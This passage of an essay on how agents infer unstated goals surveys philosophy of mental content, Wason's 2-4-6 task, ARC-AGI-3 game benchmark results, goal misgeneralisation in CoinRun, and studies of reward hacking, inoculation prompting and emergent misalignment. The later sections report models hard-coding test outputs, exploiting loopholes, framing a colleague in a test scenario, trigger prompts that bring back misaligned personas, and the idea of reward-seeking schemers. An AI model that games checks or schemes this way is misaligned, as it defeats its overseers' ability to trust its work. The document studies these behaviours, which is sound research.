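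To deal with Dretske's problem, Neander adds that if a system responds to light as a means of responding to the object that reflects it, the signal represents the object. Some critics doubt that this addition is consistent with the rest of her theory. Another worry is that, on her theory, the frog is rarely mistaken, because a pellet really is small, dark and moving. Neander can still count some responses as errors, such as when a frog with brain damage tries to catch the experimenter's hand. Her theory covers only the senses, and it would need extending to explain thoughts about tomorrow, because tomorrow does not cause those thoughts.

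The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes intermediate answers, as well as philosophers who think there is no single correct one:

| Philosopher | What the frog's signal represents | Is snapping at a pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Yes |
| Martínez | Something like a fly | Yes |
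| Dennett, Bergman | Nothing more definite than these | No definite answer |

These philosophers agree about what frogs eat and how they evolved but disagree about which part of that history determines what the signal represents, so further discoveries about frogs might not settle the question. Neander's appeal to the science of vision is reasonable, but it justifies her answer by how useful it is for explaining perception, and another answer might be more useful for explaining why frogs survive. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* notes that philosophers have been trying to solve the problem since 1990 and that the problem has helped create the impression that the whole approach may fail. Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that none of the theories based on information or function picks out content as precise as we normally assume mental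 representations have.

Making content depend on history also has a strange consequence for Donald Davidson's imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson formed by a chance collision of particles. Swampman would talk like Davidson and fool his friends, but on the standard teleological theories he has no beliefs or desires, because he has no evolutionary or personal history. Millikan and Neander accept this and say our contrary intuition is wrong. Others, such as Bence Nanay, define functions without reference to history, for example by what would help the animal now.

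### Missing evidence and missing facts

The repair agent has difficulty with "F" and "A" because it has too little evidence. Quine gives a similar example about an American coin with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. A novice believes that all Indian nickels are buffalo nickels and vice versa. He has never seen, and never will see, a coin with the Indian on the front and something else on the back. But if someone showed him one, he would call it an Indian nickel and not a buffalo nickel. Quine says this is enough to make the two terms differ in meaning for the novice now, even if nobody ever shows him such a coin.

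Similarly, if the operator would reject a repaired server whose data were gone, then "F" is not her condition, even if the agent never produces such an outcome. Preferring simple conditions amounts to guessing what she would reject, and the guess can be wrong.

The frog may be different, because natural selection had no intentions. Once we know the frog's complete history and how it would respond to everything, there is no further wish to discover. If Bergman is right, the frog's signal is vague in roughly the way "bald" is. He also argues that this sort of indeterminacy doesn't extend to human beliefs and desires, so most of the operator's wishes would still be determinate.

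Even so, an operator may not have a definite wish. Suppose the agent clears a fault by restoring the disk from a copy made ten minutes earlier, so customers lose whatever they entered in those ten minutes. The operator may never have thought about whether the data would then count as intact, and her answer might depend on how the question was worded. If so, two conditions that disagree only about this case describe her wishes equally well, and choosing the simpler one is a matter of convenience because there is no right answer. If she later decides that ten minutes is too much to lose, her decision determines what she wants from then on, but it doesn't show that the agent had misunderstood her before.

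## How well do people and AI systems work out an unstated goal?

Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960) describes one of the best-known experiments on how people work out a hidden rule from yes-or-no answers. Wason, a psychologist, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. They wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and he told them only whether each set fitted. He stressed that they should look for the rule, not just numbers that fitted it. They announced a rule when they felt highly confident, and if it was wrong they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

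The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six of the 29 students (21%) first announced the correct rule, 22 first announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule.

Nearly all the wrong rules were too narrow, and the most common was that the numbers go up by two. One student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, was told each time that the numbers fit, and then announced that rule. All four sets fit both her rule and Wason's, so she couldn't tell from them which was right. A set like 1-2-10, which fits only Wason's rule, would have shown her that hers was wrong.

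Wason checked whether each set a student tried agreed or conflicted with the reasons the student had given. The ratio of conflicting to agreeing sets averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of the 22 tried no conflicting set before announcing an answer. The 22 also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 sets, compared with 8 for the six.

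To discover her mistake, a student who thought the rule was "goes up by two" needed to test a set that broke her rule but fitted Wason's. Hearing "no" to 6-4-2 was not enough, because that set breaks both rules and she would have expected the verdict.

Three students announced the same rule more than once in different words. One said that the middle number was the average of the other two. She later said that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gave the third. The same sets of numbers satisfy both descriptions.

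Feedback on an announced rule often helped students more than feedback on their numbers. Of the 13 students who announced only one wrong rule, 10 announced the correct rule next and 3 made no further announcement. The repair agent never gets this help, because the operator judges its outcomes, not its theories. Wason noted that in real life, too, no authority tells us whether our inferences are correct.

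Even the students who found the rule couldn't have proved it by testing sets of numbers. There are infinitely many sets to test, and a rule such as "increasing, unless the third number is exactly 1,000 times the first" would also have fitted every result they saw. They had to rely on Wason's word that the rule was simple.

### When it makes sense to test what you expect to work

Later writers called the students' behaviour *confirmation bias* and treated it as irrational. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha disputed this in 1987. As Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, explain, Klayman and Ha separated two things that the label runs together. A *positive test* tries a case that the learner's guess says will fit. That isn't the same as avoiding refutation, because the answer can still be "no". Whether it can be depends on how the guess relates to the rule:

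| Guess | Actual rule | Refuted by a set expected to fit? | Refuted by a set expected not to fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes up by two (too narrow) | Increasing | Never | Yes, such as 1-2-10 |
| Increasing (too broad) | Increasing even numbers | Yes, such as 1-2-3 | Never |
| All even (overlapping) | Increasing | Yes, such as 6-4-2 | Yes, such as 1-2-3 |

Wason's students were in the first row, the only one where positive tests are useless.

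The strategy is often sensible because, when success is rare, a learner that tests outcomes outside its guess will mostly see the failures it expected. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 outcomes are acceptable, and the learner's guess also picks out 10, of which 5 are right. If it tries a random outcome from its guess, it has a 50% chance of refuting the guess. If it tries a random one of the other 990, the chance is about 0.5%, because only 5 of those are acceptable.

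About one in six random sets of three numbers fits Wason's rule, because three different numbers can come in six orders and only one is increasing. A student who believed the rule was "goes up by two" and tried eight random sets from a wide range of numbers would have had about a 77% chance of refuting it. If she tried only sets that go up by two, she would never refute it, because they all fit Wason's rule as well.

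The repair agent's year of identical repairs had the same weakness, but each repair also succeeded, which is what the operator was paying for. Wason's students lost nothing when a set didn't fit, so they had less reason to stick to sets they expected to fit.

### Language models on hidden-rule tasks

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of Wason's task to eight language models. They ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so they tested eleven versions in all. Each game started with three whole numbers that fitted four rules. For example, 79, 43, 31 fits "all prime", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "never increasing". In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess, proposed another set of three numbers, and learned whether that set fitted the hidden rule.

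The models found the rule in between 6% and 73% of games, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Jhaveri and colleagues count 21 of Wason's 29 students (72%) as eventually finding his rule, but this figure isn't comparable with the models' scores. The rules were different, Wason told his students when an announced rule was wrong, and the models got credit for stating the right rule in any round, even if they then abandoned it.

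All eleven versions mostly proposed sets that fitted their own guess. The ratio of conflicting to agreeing sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and versions with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. But the ratio doesn't fully explain their success. Jhaveri and colleagues tested three models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and all three found the rule more often with it, even though they proposed a smaller share of conflicting sets. The smallest model's success rate rose from 6% to 21%.

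The researchers then gave the model two instructions that psychologists had used to help people. One was to pick a property of its last set and propose a set with the opposite property. The other was to find two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covered everything DAX didn't. With the second instruction, the feedback was "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". The new labels add no information, but they give the learner a reason to be curious about the sets that don't fit.

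The instructions raised average success from 42% to 56% among the six versions that reasoned step by step. Among the other five, the advice about opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, while the DAX and MED instruction lowered it to 13%.

Bertolazzi and colleagues used categories of things instead of numbers, partly because models have probably read about the 2-4-6 task. A model saw three items and had to work out which category the hidden rule named. In every game, the researchers chose items that would make a natural first guess too narrow. For example, a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a *Tarsius glis* are all vertebrates, but the rule was "animals".

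The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of 100 games, and the worst, GPT-5-Nano, in 12%. Models that relied more on positive tests succeeded less often (rank correlation −0.78). Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning, none of which succeeded in more than 41% of games. The researchers designed the games to put positive tests at a disadvantage, so the results don't show that models should avoid them elsewhere.

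Each model also did the checking in its own games, and most models gave the right verdict in about 85–95% of the cases a human annotator reviewed. The wrong verdicts had no detectable effect on success.

Some failures came from looking for the wrong kind of rule. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it guessed at some point that the rule was about a property of the words themselves, such as their first letter. More verdicts can rule out such guesses one at a time, but many others remain. People make progress partly because they don't seriously consider most of them.

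### Games with no stated goal

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests of AI reasoning, released a much richer test of the same ability. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games, each with several levels. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move, or select a cell. The game waits for each move, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

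Nobody tells the player how to win. In its prompt, the foundation tells AI models that they are playing a game and "Your goal is to win". The rest of the prompt only explains how to reply. After each action, the model receives the new picture and the number of the level it is on. When that number goes up, the model has met the condition for completing a level, whatever that was.

The designers limited how much a player's prior knowledge could help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they don't use conventions such as green for "go". They do rely on what psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as the expectation that objects persist, that things can be inside other things, and that some objects pursue goals. The first level is a deliberately easy introduction.

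The foundation also tried to prevent wins by luck. A program made random moves in each game, first for up to 50,000 steps and then for a million, and it was not supposed to win any level after the first. The designers allowed at most one win in 10,000 random attempts at a level. At that rate, finding out whether a random attempt won gives about 0.0015 bits of information, so a player who relied on random search would learn almost nothing. First levels can be easier, and in a game called ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

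The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a person completes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model's efficiency is 10/100, and its score for the level is the square of that, or 1%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the fifth for 5/15, so a model that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

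Counting actions lowers the scores of programs that succeed by trying many actions with little understanding. The winning program in a 2025 preview competition learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried those. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58% on games it hadn't seen before. The foundation describes this approach as exploring as much as possible in the hope of reaching a winning combination by chance.

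### What "humans solve 100%" means

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level without help. If fewer did, the foundation sent the game back to its designer to fix. As many as eight of the ten people may therefore have failed at a given game, though many games had six or more finishers.

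An average person would score well below 100% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. The human standard for each level comes from the people who completed it, so those who gave up don't lower it.

The first AI scores were very low, even when measured against the average person. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.20%, according to the foundation's revised paper of April 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original figures from March, when the human standard was the second-best of the ten players and the best model scored 0.37%. By either standard,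 the models failed most of the introductory levels or took far too many actions on them.

### A level won on a false theory

In May 2026, ARC Prize examined how two newer models were failing. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recorded games and the reasoning the models wrote while playing. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%.

Opus won the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions, which looked competent. But it wrongly believed that clicking teleported the character it was controlling, and the first level happened to be winnable despite this mistake. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus decided that it had to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

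Opus's only feedback on the first level was that 36 actions didn't complete it and one did. Many theories fit that feedback, including the true one, and after winning, Opus had no reason to question its own. ARC Prize concludes that an early win can make a model more confident in a misconception, which it then takes into the next level.

In another game, cd82, Opus had learned by its sixth step that one key rotated a container and another poured or dipped paint. It never worked out that the goal was to use these actions to reproduce a target shown in the top left of the screen, and it scored zero.

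In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirroring but kept wondering whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Opus identified the mirroring almost at once and won the first level. On the second level, it discovered that it could move the mirror line, but then started inventing rules about punching holes.

This evidence has some weaknesses. AI tools did the initial analysis, though a person checked their findings. GPT-5.5 doesn't normally reveal its reasoning, so the foundation studied it in a separate run with different settings. A model's written reasoning also may not fully explain its actions. The evidence for a false theory in ka59 is still fairly convincing, because that theory would predict the failure on level 2.

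### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

The scores then rose quickly. These are official results on private games:

| Announced in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, revised April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

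The two results for GPT-6 Astra came out on the same day and differ mainly in the memory the model had. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can see of its own past. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

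OpenAI reported in July that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

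That was higher than Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison isn't fair because OpenAI used the easier public games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings of this kind if testers report them clearly. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark.

GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". The games and the level-complete signal were the same in each case, so more informative feedback didn't cause the improvement. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been failures to remember. GPT-5.5 tended to return to theories it had already considered, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that has no access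 to its earlier reasoning.

With the adapter, Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That would be hard to do by accident. A system with a false theory can complete one forgiving level, as happened in ka59, but it is much less likely to complete every level of nearly every game in so few actions.

Later results support the same conclusion. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. The research group Tufa Labs scored 72.56% to win the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, which requires entrants to publish systems that run offline.

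### What the players had besides verdicts

None of this shows that success-or-failure feedback alone is enough to identify a goal. A player who couldn't see the screen and learned only when a level was complete would be much like the agent searching for one exact combination of 20 settings. Even after finding a winning sequence of keys, the player wouldn't know what the game was about.

Real players see the whole grid and what each action does to it, but Opus's failure in cd82 shows that this isn't always enough to find the goal. A player also has to assume something about what the designer intended, for example that a picture in the corner of the screen shows what to make.

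In these games such assumptions are usually right, because people designed the games for other people to work out. The first level is meant to teach the player, and any game that left nearly all ten testers stuck was revised. The remaining goals are therefore ones that people can find by relying on their usual expectations. An operator who rejects repairs hasn't first tested whether other people can work out what she wants.

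How much AI models rely on similar expectations is harder to tell. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. The article also describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. It had received no verdicts yet, so it had only the picture and its existing expectations to go on. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older model.

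The foundation's tests show that a model's score can depend heavily on having the right expectations about a game. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around Opus 4.6 using strategies they had developed on a few public games. With the harness, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another game.

ARC-AGI-3 also measures wins, whereas Wason asked for the rule itself. A player whose theory differs from the designer's only in situations that no level contains can still win every level, so the score wouldn't reveal the difference.

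The games also leave out one of the repair agent's difficulties, which is that the feedback may not match the goal. ARC Prize notes that the games' goals are closed-ended, and the program that announces a completed level also defines what completing it means, so the feedback can't be wrong about the goal. An operator who judges repairs by whether an alarm is silent can reward a repair that doesn't achieve what the operator wants. Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is no evidence that a player would notice this mismatch.

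## What different goals has the same success signal taught trained systems?

When several goals would have made a system equally successful in training, researchers can later put it in a situation where those goals lead to different behaviour and see what it does.

### A coin at the end of every level

In the best-known case, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a small network from scratch to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Collecting the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the attempt, and nothing else earned a reward. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

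The same outcomes therefore satisfied both "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end", so no amount of training on these levels could have distinguished the two goals. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent's skills carried over to the new levels, but it used them to pursue something other than the coin. An agent that had only memorised sequences of moves would have died or got stuck.

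An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

### How much variety was enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin at test, and doing it in a larger share of levels helped more.

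When only 2% of training levels place the coin randomly, a mistaken goal barely lowers an agent's success rate. If an agent that ignores the coin still picks up 55% of the randomly placed ones, it fails in 45% of those levels, which lowers its overall success rate by about 0.9 percentage points. Those few failures were still enough to change what the agents pursued.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result, then varied training differently by spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level. The resulting agent could handle coins anywhere.

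Similar variety was less effective in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner. Larger regions improved the results, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A rule such as "go towards the upper right, then look for cheese" would explain this, because it succeeds whenever the cheese is near the corner.

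In another maze, the training target was a yellow diagonal line. In testing, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials, excluding trials where the red line was in the way). The training rewards did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned.

A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys more easily because it came across them more often than rewards. Marklund and colleagues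 analysed this mistake of treating a means as an end in their three-state example.

### Two goals in one agent

The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chose its moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward to expect from each situation. The training method used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. To find out what each part had learned, the researchers changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could pass through it.

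The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time instead of stopping, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". But the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not detectably depend on whether a coin was visible. The same rewards had therefore taught two parts of one agent different goals, neither of which was to get the coin.

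### The same answers with a different request

Unlike the CoinRun agent, language models start with extensive knowledge from pretraining and receive written instructions. In 2025, two groups of researchers used these differences to change what a model learned from a fixed set of answers.

Both used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce existing answers, without making its own attempts or getting verdicts on them. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) started with coding problems that each showed one test. Every training answer cheated by hard-coding the test's expected result. Exploiting a flaw in a check is called *reward hacking*.

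A model trained on these answers learned to cheat. Wichers and colleagues then trained other copies on the same answers but added a sentence to each prompt, asking for code that would pass the visible test and fail on other inputs. When they tested these copies without the added sentence, the copies cheated less and wrote more correct solutions. With two of the four sentences tried, the copies did better than the model had before training, although they had trained only on examples of cheating. The researchers think the copies still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

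The control experiment used instructions unrelated to cheating, such as an instruction not to write any C#. These worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and testing can't explain the whole effect.

One of their other experiments had the same ambiguity as CoinRun. They trained a model on conversations in which a user proposes an answer to a mathematics problem, and the model praises the user and confirms the answer. The user was always right, so "agree with the user" and "say what is true" fitted the data equally well. After ordinary training, the model often agreed with users who were wrong. It later did this less often with most training prompts that told it the user was right, or to behave as if the user were right. The method was sensitive to wording, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

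Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method in *Inoculation Prompting* with Spanish answers written entirely in capitals. A model trained on these answers later used both. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish without the capitals.

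They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start expressing hostility to people. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

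For insecure code, a prompt that described the hidden flaws also worked. A nearly identical placebo that didn't mention flaws failed, as did a meaningless string of characters. Tan and colleagues suggest that making the bad behaviour less surprising with a prompt reduces the pressure during training to change the model in general.

Their suggestion can be described in terms of two candidate rules, "write code that cheats" and "write code that cheats when asked to." If the prompts never ask for cheating, only the first rule explains the answers. If every prompt asks for it, both rules do, and a model that already follows instructions needs to change very little to adopt the second.

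### When the old behaviour returns

A simpler mechanism explains part of the effect. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that a model may tie whatever it learns to any fixed prompt present throughout training and absent at test. Across seven set-ups, they found that this can suppress wanted as well as unwanted behaviour. Rewording the training prompts weakened the tie, but it often brought back the unwanted behaviour too. Riché and Warncke couldn't determine exactly how much of the original effect this explains, and it seems to vary strongly between set-ups.

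If the model has learned a rule about when to misbehave, the right prompt should bring the behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this using data that can lead a model to identify as Hitler. One of the prompts used in training was to answer as a well-known 20th-century person might have. None of the models identified as Hitler when tested without a prompt, but they did so 90% of the time when tested with that training prompt.

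| Condition at test | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no prompt | 11% |
| Inoculated training, no prompt | 2% |
| Inoculated training, some other prompts | up to 13% |

A prompt can bring the behaviour back even if it doesn't mean the same thing as the training prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in its training prompts and found that a negated version of the prompt often still produced misaligned behaviour. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring back more of the behaviour when the model's internal activity resembles its activity under the training prompt, and this resemblance is a better predictor than similarity between the texts alone.

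### Training on verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a request to cheat affects both what the model writes in its attempts and how it interprets success, so the comparison is less clean than in supervised training.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models whose training prompts included the line "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." Both models exploited a loophole in nearly 100% of attempts. When the researchers removed the line at test time, the cheating almost disappeared.

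In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied the wider effects of learning to cheat. They followed a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that prompts describing the cheating as acceptable prevented this.

Jose and Stastny took 103 coding problems and changed the tests so that correct code would fail. A model could still pass by hard-coding the expected outputs or by ending the program before the tests ran. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the pass-or-fail results, with five runs for each condition in this part of the study. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so in about 100% of attempts.

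The researchers then measured misconduct in unrelated settings. In one, the model could frame a human colleague for a legal violation to gain influence. They averaged ten such measures into one score. Models that had learned to cheat under ordinary prompts scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Other models learned to cheat under prompts that included the sentence "Your only goal is to pass the tests" and described cheating as acceptable in this case. Their scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to cheat.

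Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this view of cheating in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after the same training on verdicts, its scores in four runs were between 0.37 and 0.55, all worse than in any run without the documents.

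Another set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. After further training on verdicts, the model trained on them gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but have trouble overriding an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model learns in pretraining. They tested only one model and one set of coding problems.

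Evidence from other models is less consistent. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. The models learned to cheat reliably, but the wider misalignment varied. In the four most misaligned runs where the prompt described the hacks, the overall misalignment rate was between 4.0% and 6.4%. After training on documents about reward hacking, one model framed its colleague in 65% of trials.

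Jose and Stastny report that inoculation showed no measurable benefit in these experiments. A reader commenting on Golechha and colleagues' post noted that a prompt asking the model to cheat had produced the highest average misalignment. The respondent agreed that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw a conclusion. Inoculation is therefore better supported for supervised training than for training on success-or-failure verdicts.

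### Motives that would earn the same reward

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model*, a way to predict which motives training is likely to produce. As Mallen explains in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, it treats a model's motives as patterns of thought that compete for influence. A pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to reinforce it. To predict a model's motives, we ask which patterns would lead to those actions.

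Several quite different patterns would. If the check is reliable, the repair agent could earn the same reward with any of these motives:

- *Doing the task.* The agent wants the fault gone and the data intact.
- *Passing the check.* The agent wants the verdict "resolved", or the reward that comes with it, for its own sake. Mallen calls agents of this kind fitness-seekers.
- *Seeking reward for a further end.* The agent wants something else in the long run and seeks reward so that training will leave it in a position to get it. Mallen calls these agents schemers.
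- *A mixture.* The agent has a collection of habits that worked in training, such as silencing alarms and writing reassuring log entries. Mallen calls this a kludge.

The reward doesn't determine which of these goals a system learns, because every way of acting that always succeeds gets the same top score. Other features of the training may make one goal more likely than another.

When a check is accurate, an agent that cares only about doing the task is at no disadvantage to one that wants to pass the check. If the check has errors that an agent can exploit, the agent that cares only about the task will earn less reward. The software tests that reject correct code create this disadvantage. According to the testing organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), AI agents in one evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by a wish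 to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Almost any long-term goal could lead an agent to seek reward as a means to that goal. But the agent would have to understand that it is in training and plan beyond the current task, which the CoinRun agent could not do. A mixture requires much less understanding. It should do well when the training situations resemble one another, because habits that work in one will work in the rest. The agent that collected too many keys fits this description best.

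Mallen himself raises the most serious objections to the model. It leaves out many of the specific ways a motive could arise, as well as the effect of an AI system reflecting on what it wants, which he says might be the main cause of its motives. He compares this with human evolution, which doesn't explain much of what people want because culture shaped it later. AI systems that share memories and keep learning might likewise acquire new motives after training.

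The model also can't rank motives that lead to identical behaviour in training. Jose and Stastny's models ended up cheating at about the same rate whether or not their prompts described cheating as acceptable, but the two groups behaved differently elsewhere. To predict that difference, we would need to know what the models already associated with cheating.

### When systems learn the intended goal

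Researchers designed most of these experiments to make trained systems learn the wrong goal, so the results may make that outcome seem more common than it is. Several of the experiments also contain evidence that the intended goal is often easy to learn.

The CoinRun agent had no instructions and no earlier experience of coins, so it had little to indicate that the coin mattered more than the wall. A language model asked to repair a server has been trained on a lot of text about why people want servers repaired. The request rules out most of the 65,536 conditions before the first verdict, and background knowledge makes many of the rest unlikely. If the check also tests for what was requested, the verdicts only have to make the model better at a task it has already identified.

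Wichers and colleagues' results support this view. Their models trained only on solutions that cheated, but with the right training prompts, they later wrote more honest solutions. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, runs that never learned to cheat showed no clear increase in misalignment, so training on verdicts wasn't harmful in itself.

Learning to cheat doesn't always change a model's wider aims. In Golechha and colleagues' four most misaligned runs with described hacks, the models gave misaligned answers to 1–3.5% of direct questions about their goals and values. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes models trained only by reinforcement learning that also cheated without becoming severely misaligned.

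The counterargument is strongest for ordinary requests, where the wording and the check agree, and weaker when they conflict. Golechha and colleagues explicitly told models in their prompts not to use the loopholes, but most of the models learned to use them anyway.

Even when a system learns the intended goal, the success-or-failure verdicts may have contributed little. Inoculation changes the prompt but keeps the answers the same, so any difference in what the models learn must come from the prompt's wording and what the models already associate with it.

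### How much a test can show about motives

Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't aiming for it, but left several other goals possible. The permeable wall ruled out "go to the wall and stay there". "Move right" and "move away from the start" still fit, because the agent always started at the left. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might explain the behaviour in their experiments, and say they needed only to show that a plausible goal exists.

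To decide whether behaviour is directed at a goal, they used a method that Orseau and colleagues published in 2018. It compares how probable the behaviour would be for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it would be for a device following a fixed rule. They tested it on artificial paths across a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a path to the goal's old position a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random.

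However, the calculation needs a list of possible goals and a starting probability for each. Langosco and colleagues say that this list is hard to define in general and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The result also describes only how the agent acts, not whether anything inside the network represents a goal.

Researchers testing language models have to choose prompts as well as situations. *Conditional misalignment* found a behaviour 90% of the time with the training prompt, but a test without that prompt would have shown no sign of it. A low rate of misconduct is therefore evidence only about prompts similar to those tested.

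A model's answers about its attitudes don't reliably show what goals it has learned. Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents, and it approved of reward hacking even when it judged its own cheating solutions. Learning to cheat still made it more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents.

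## What would tell the remaining candidates apart?

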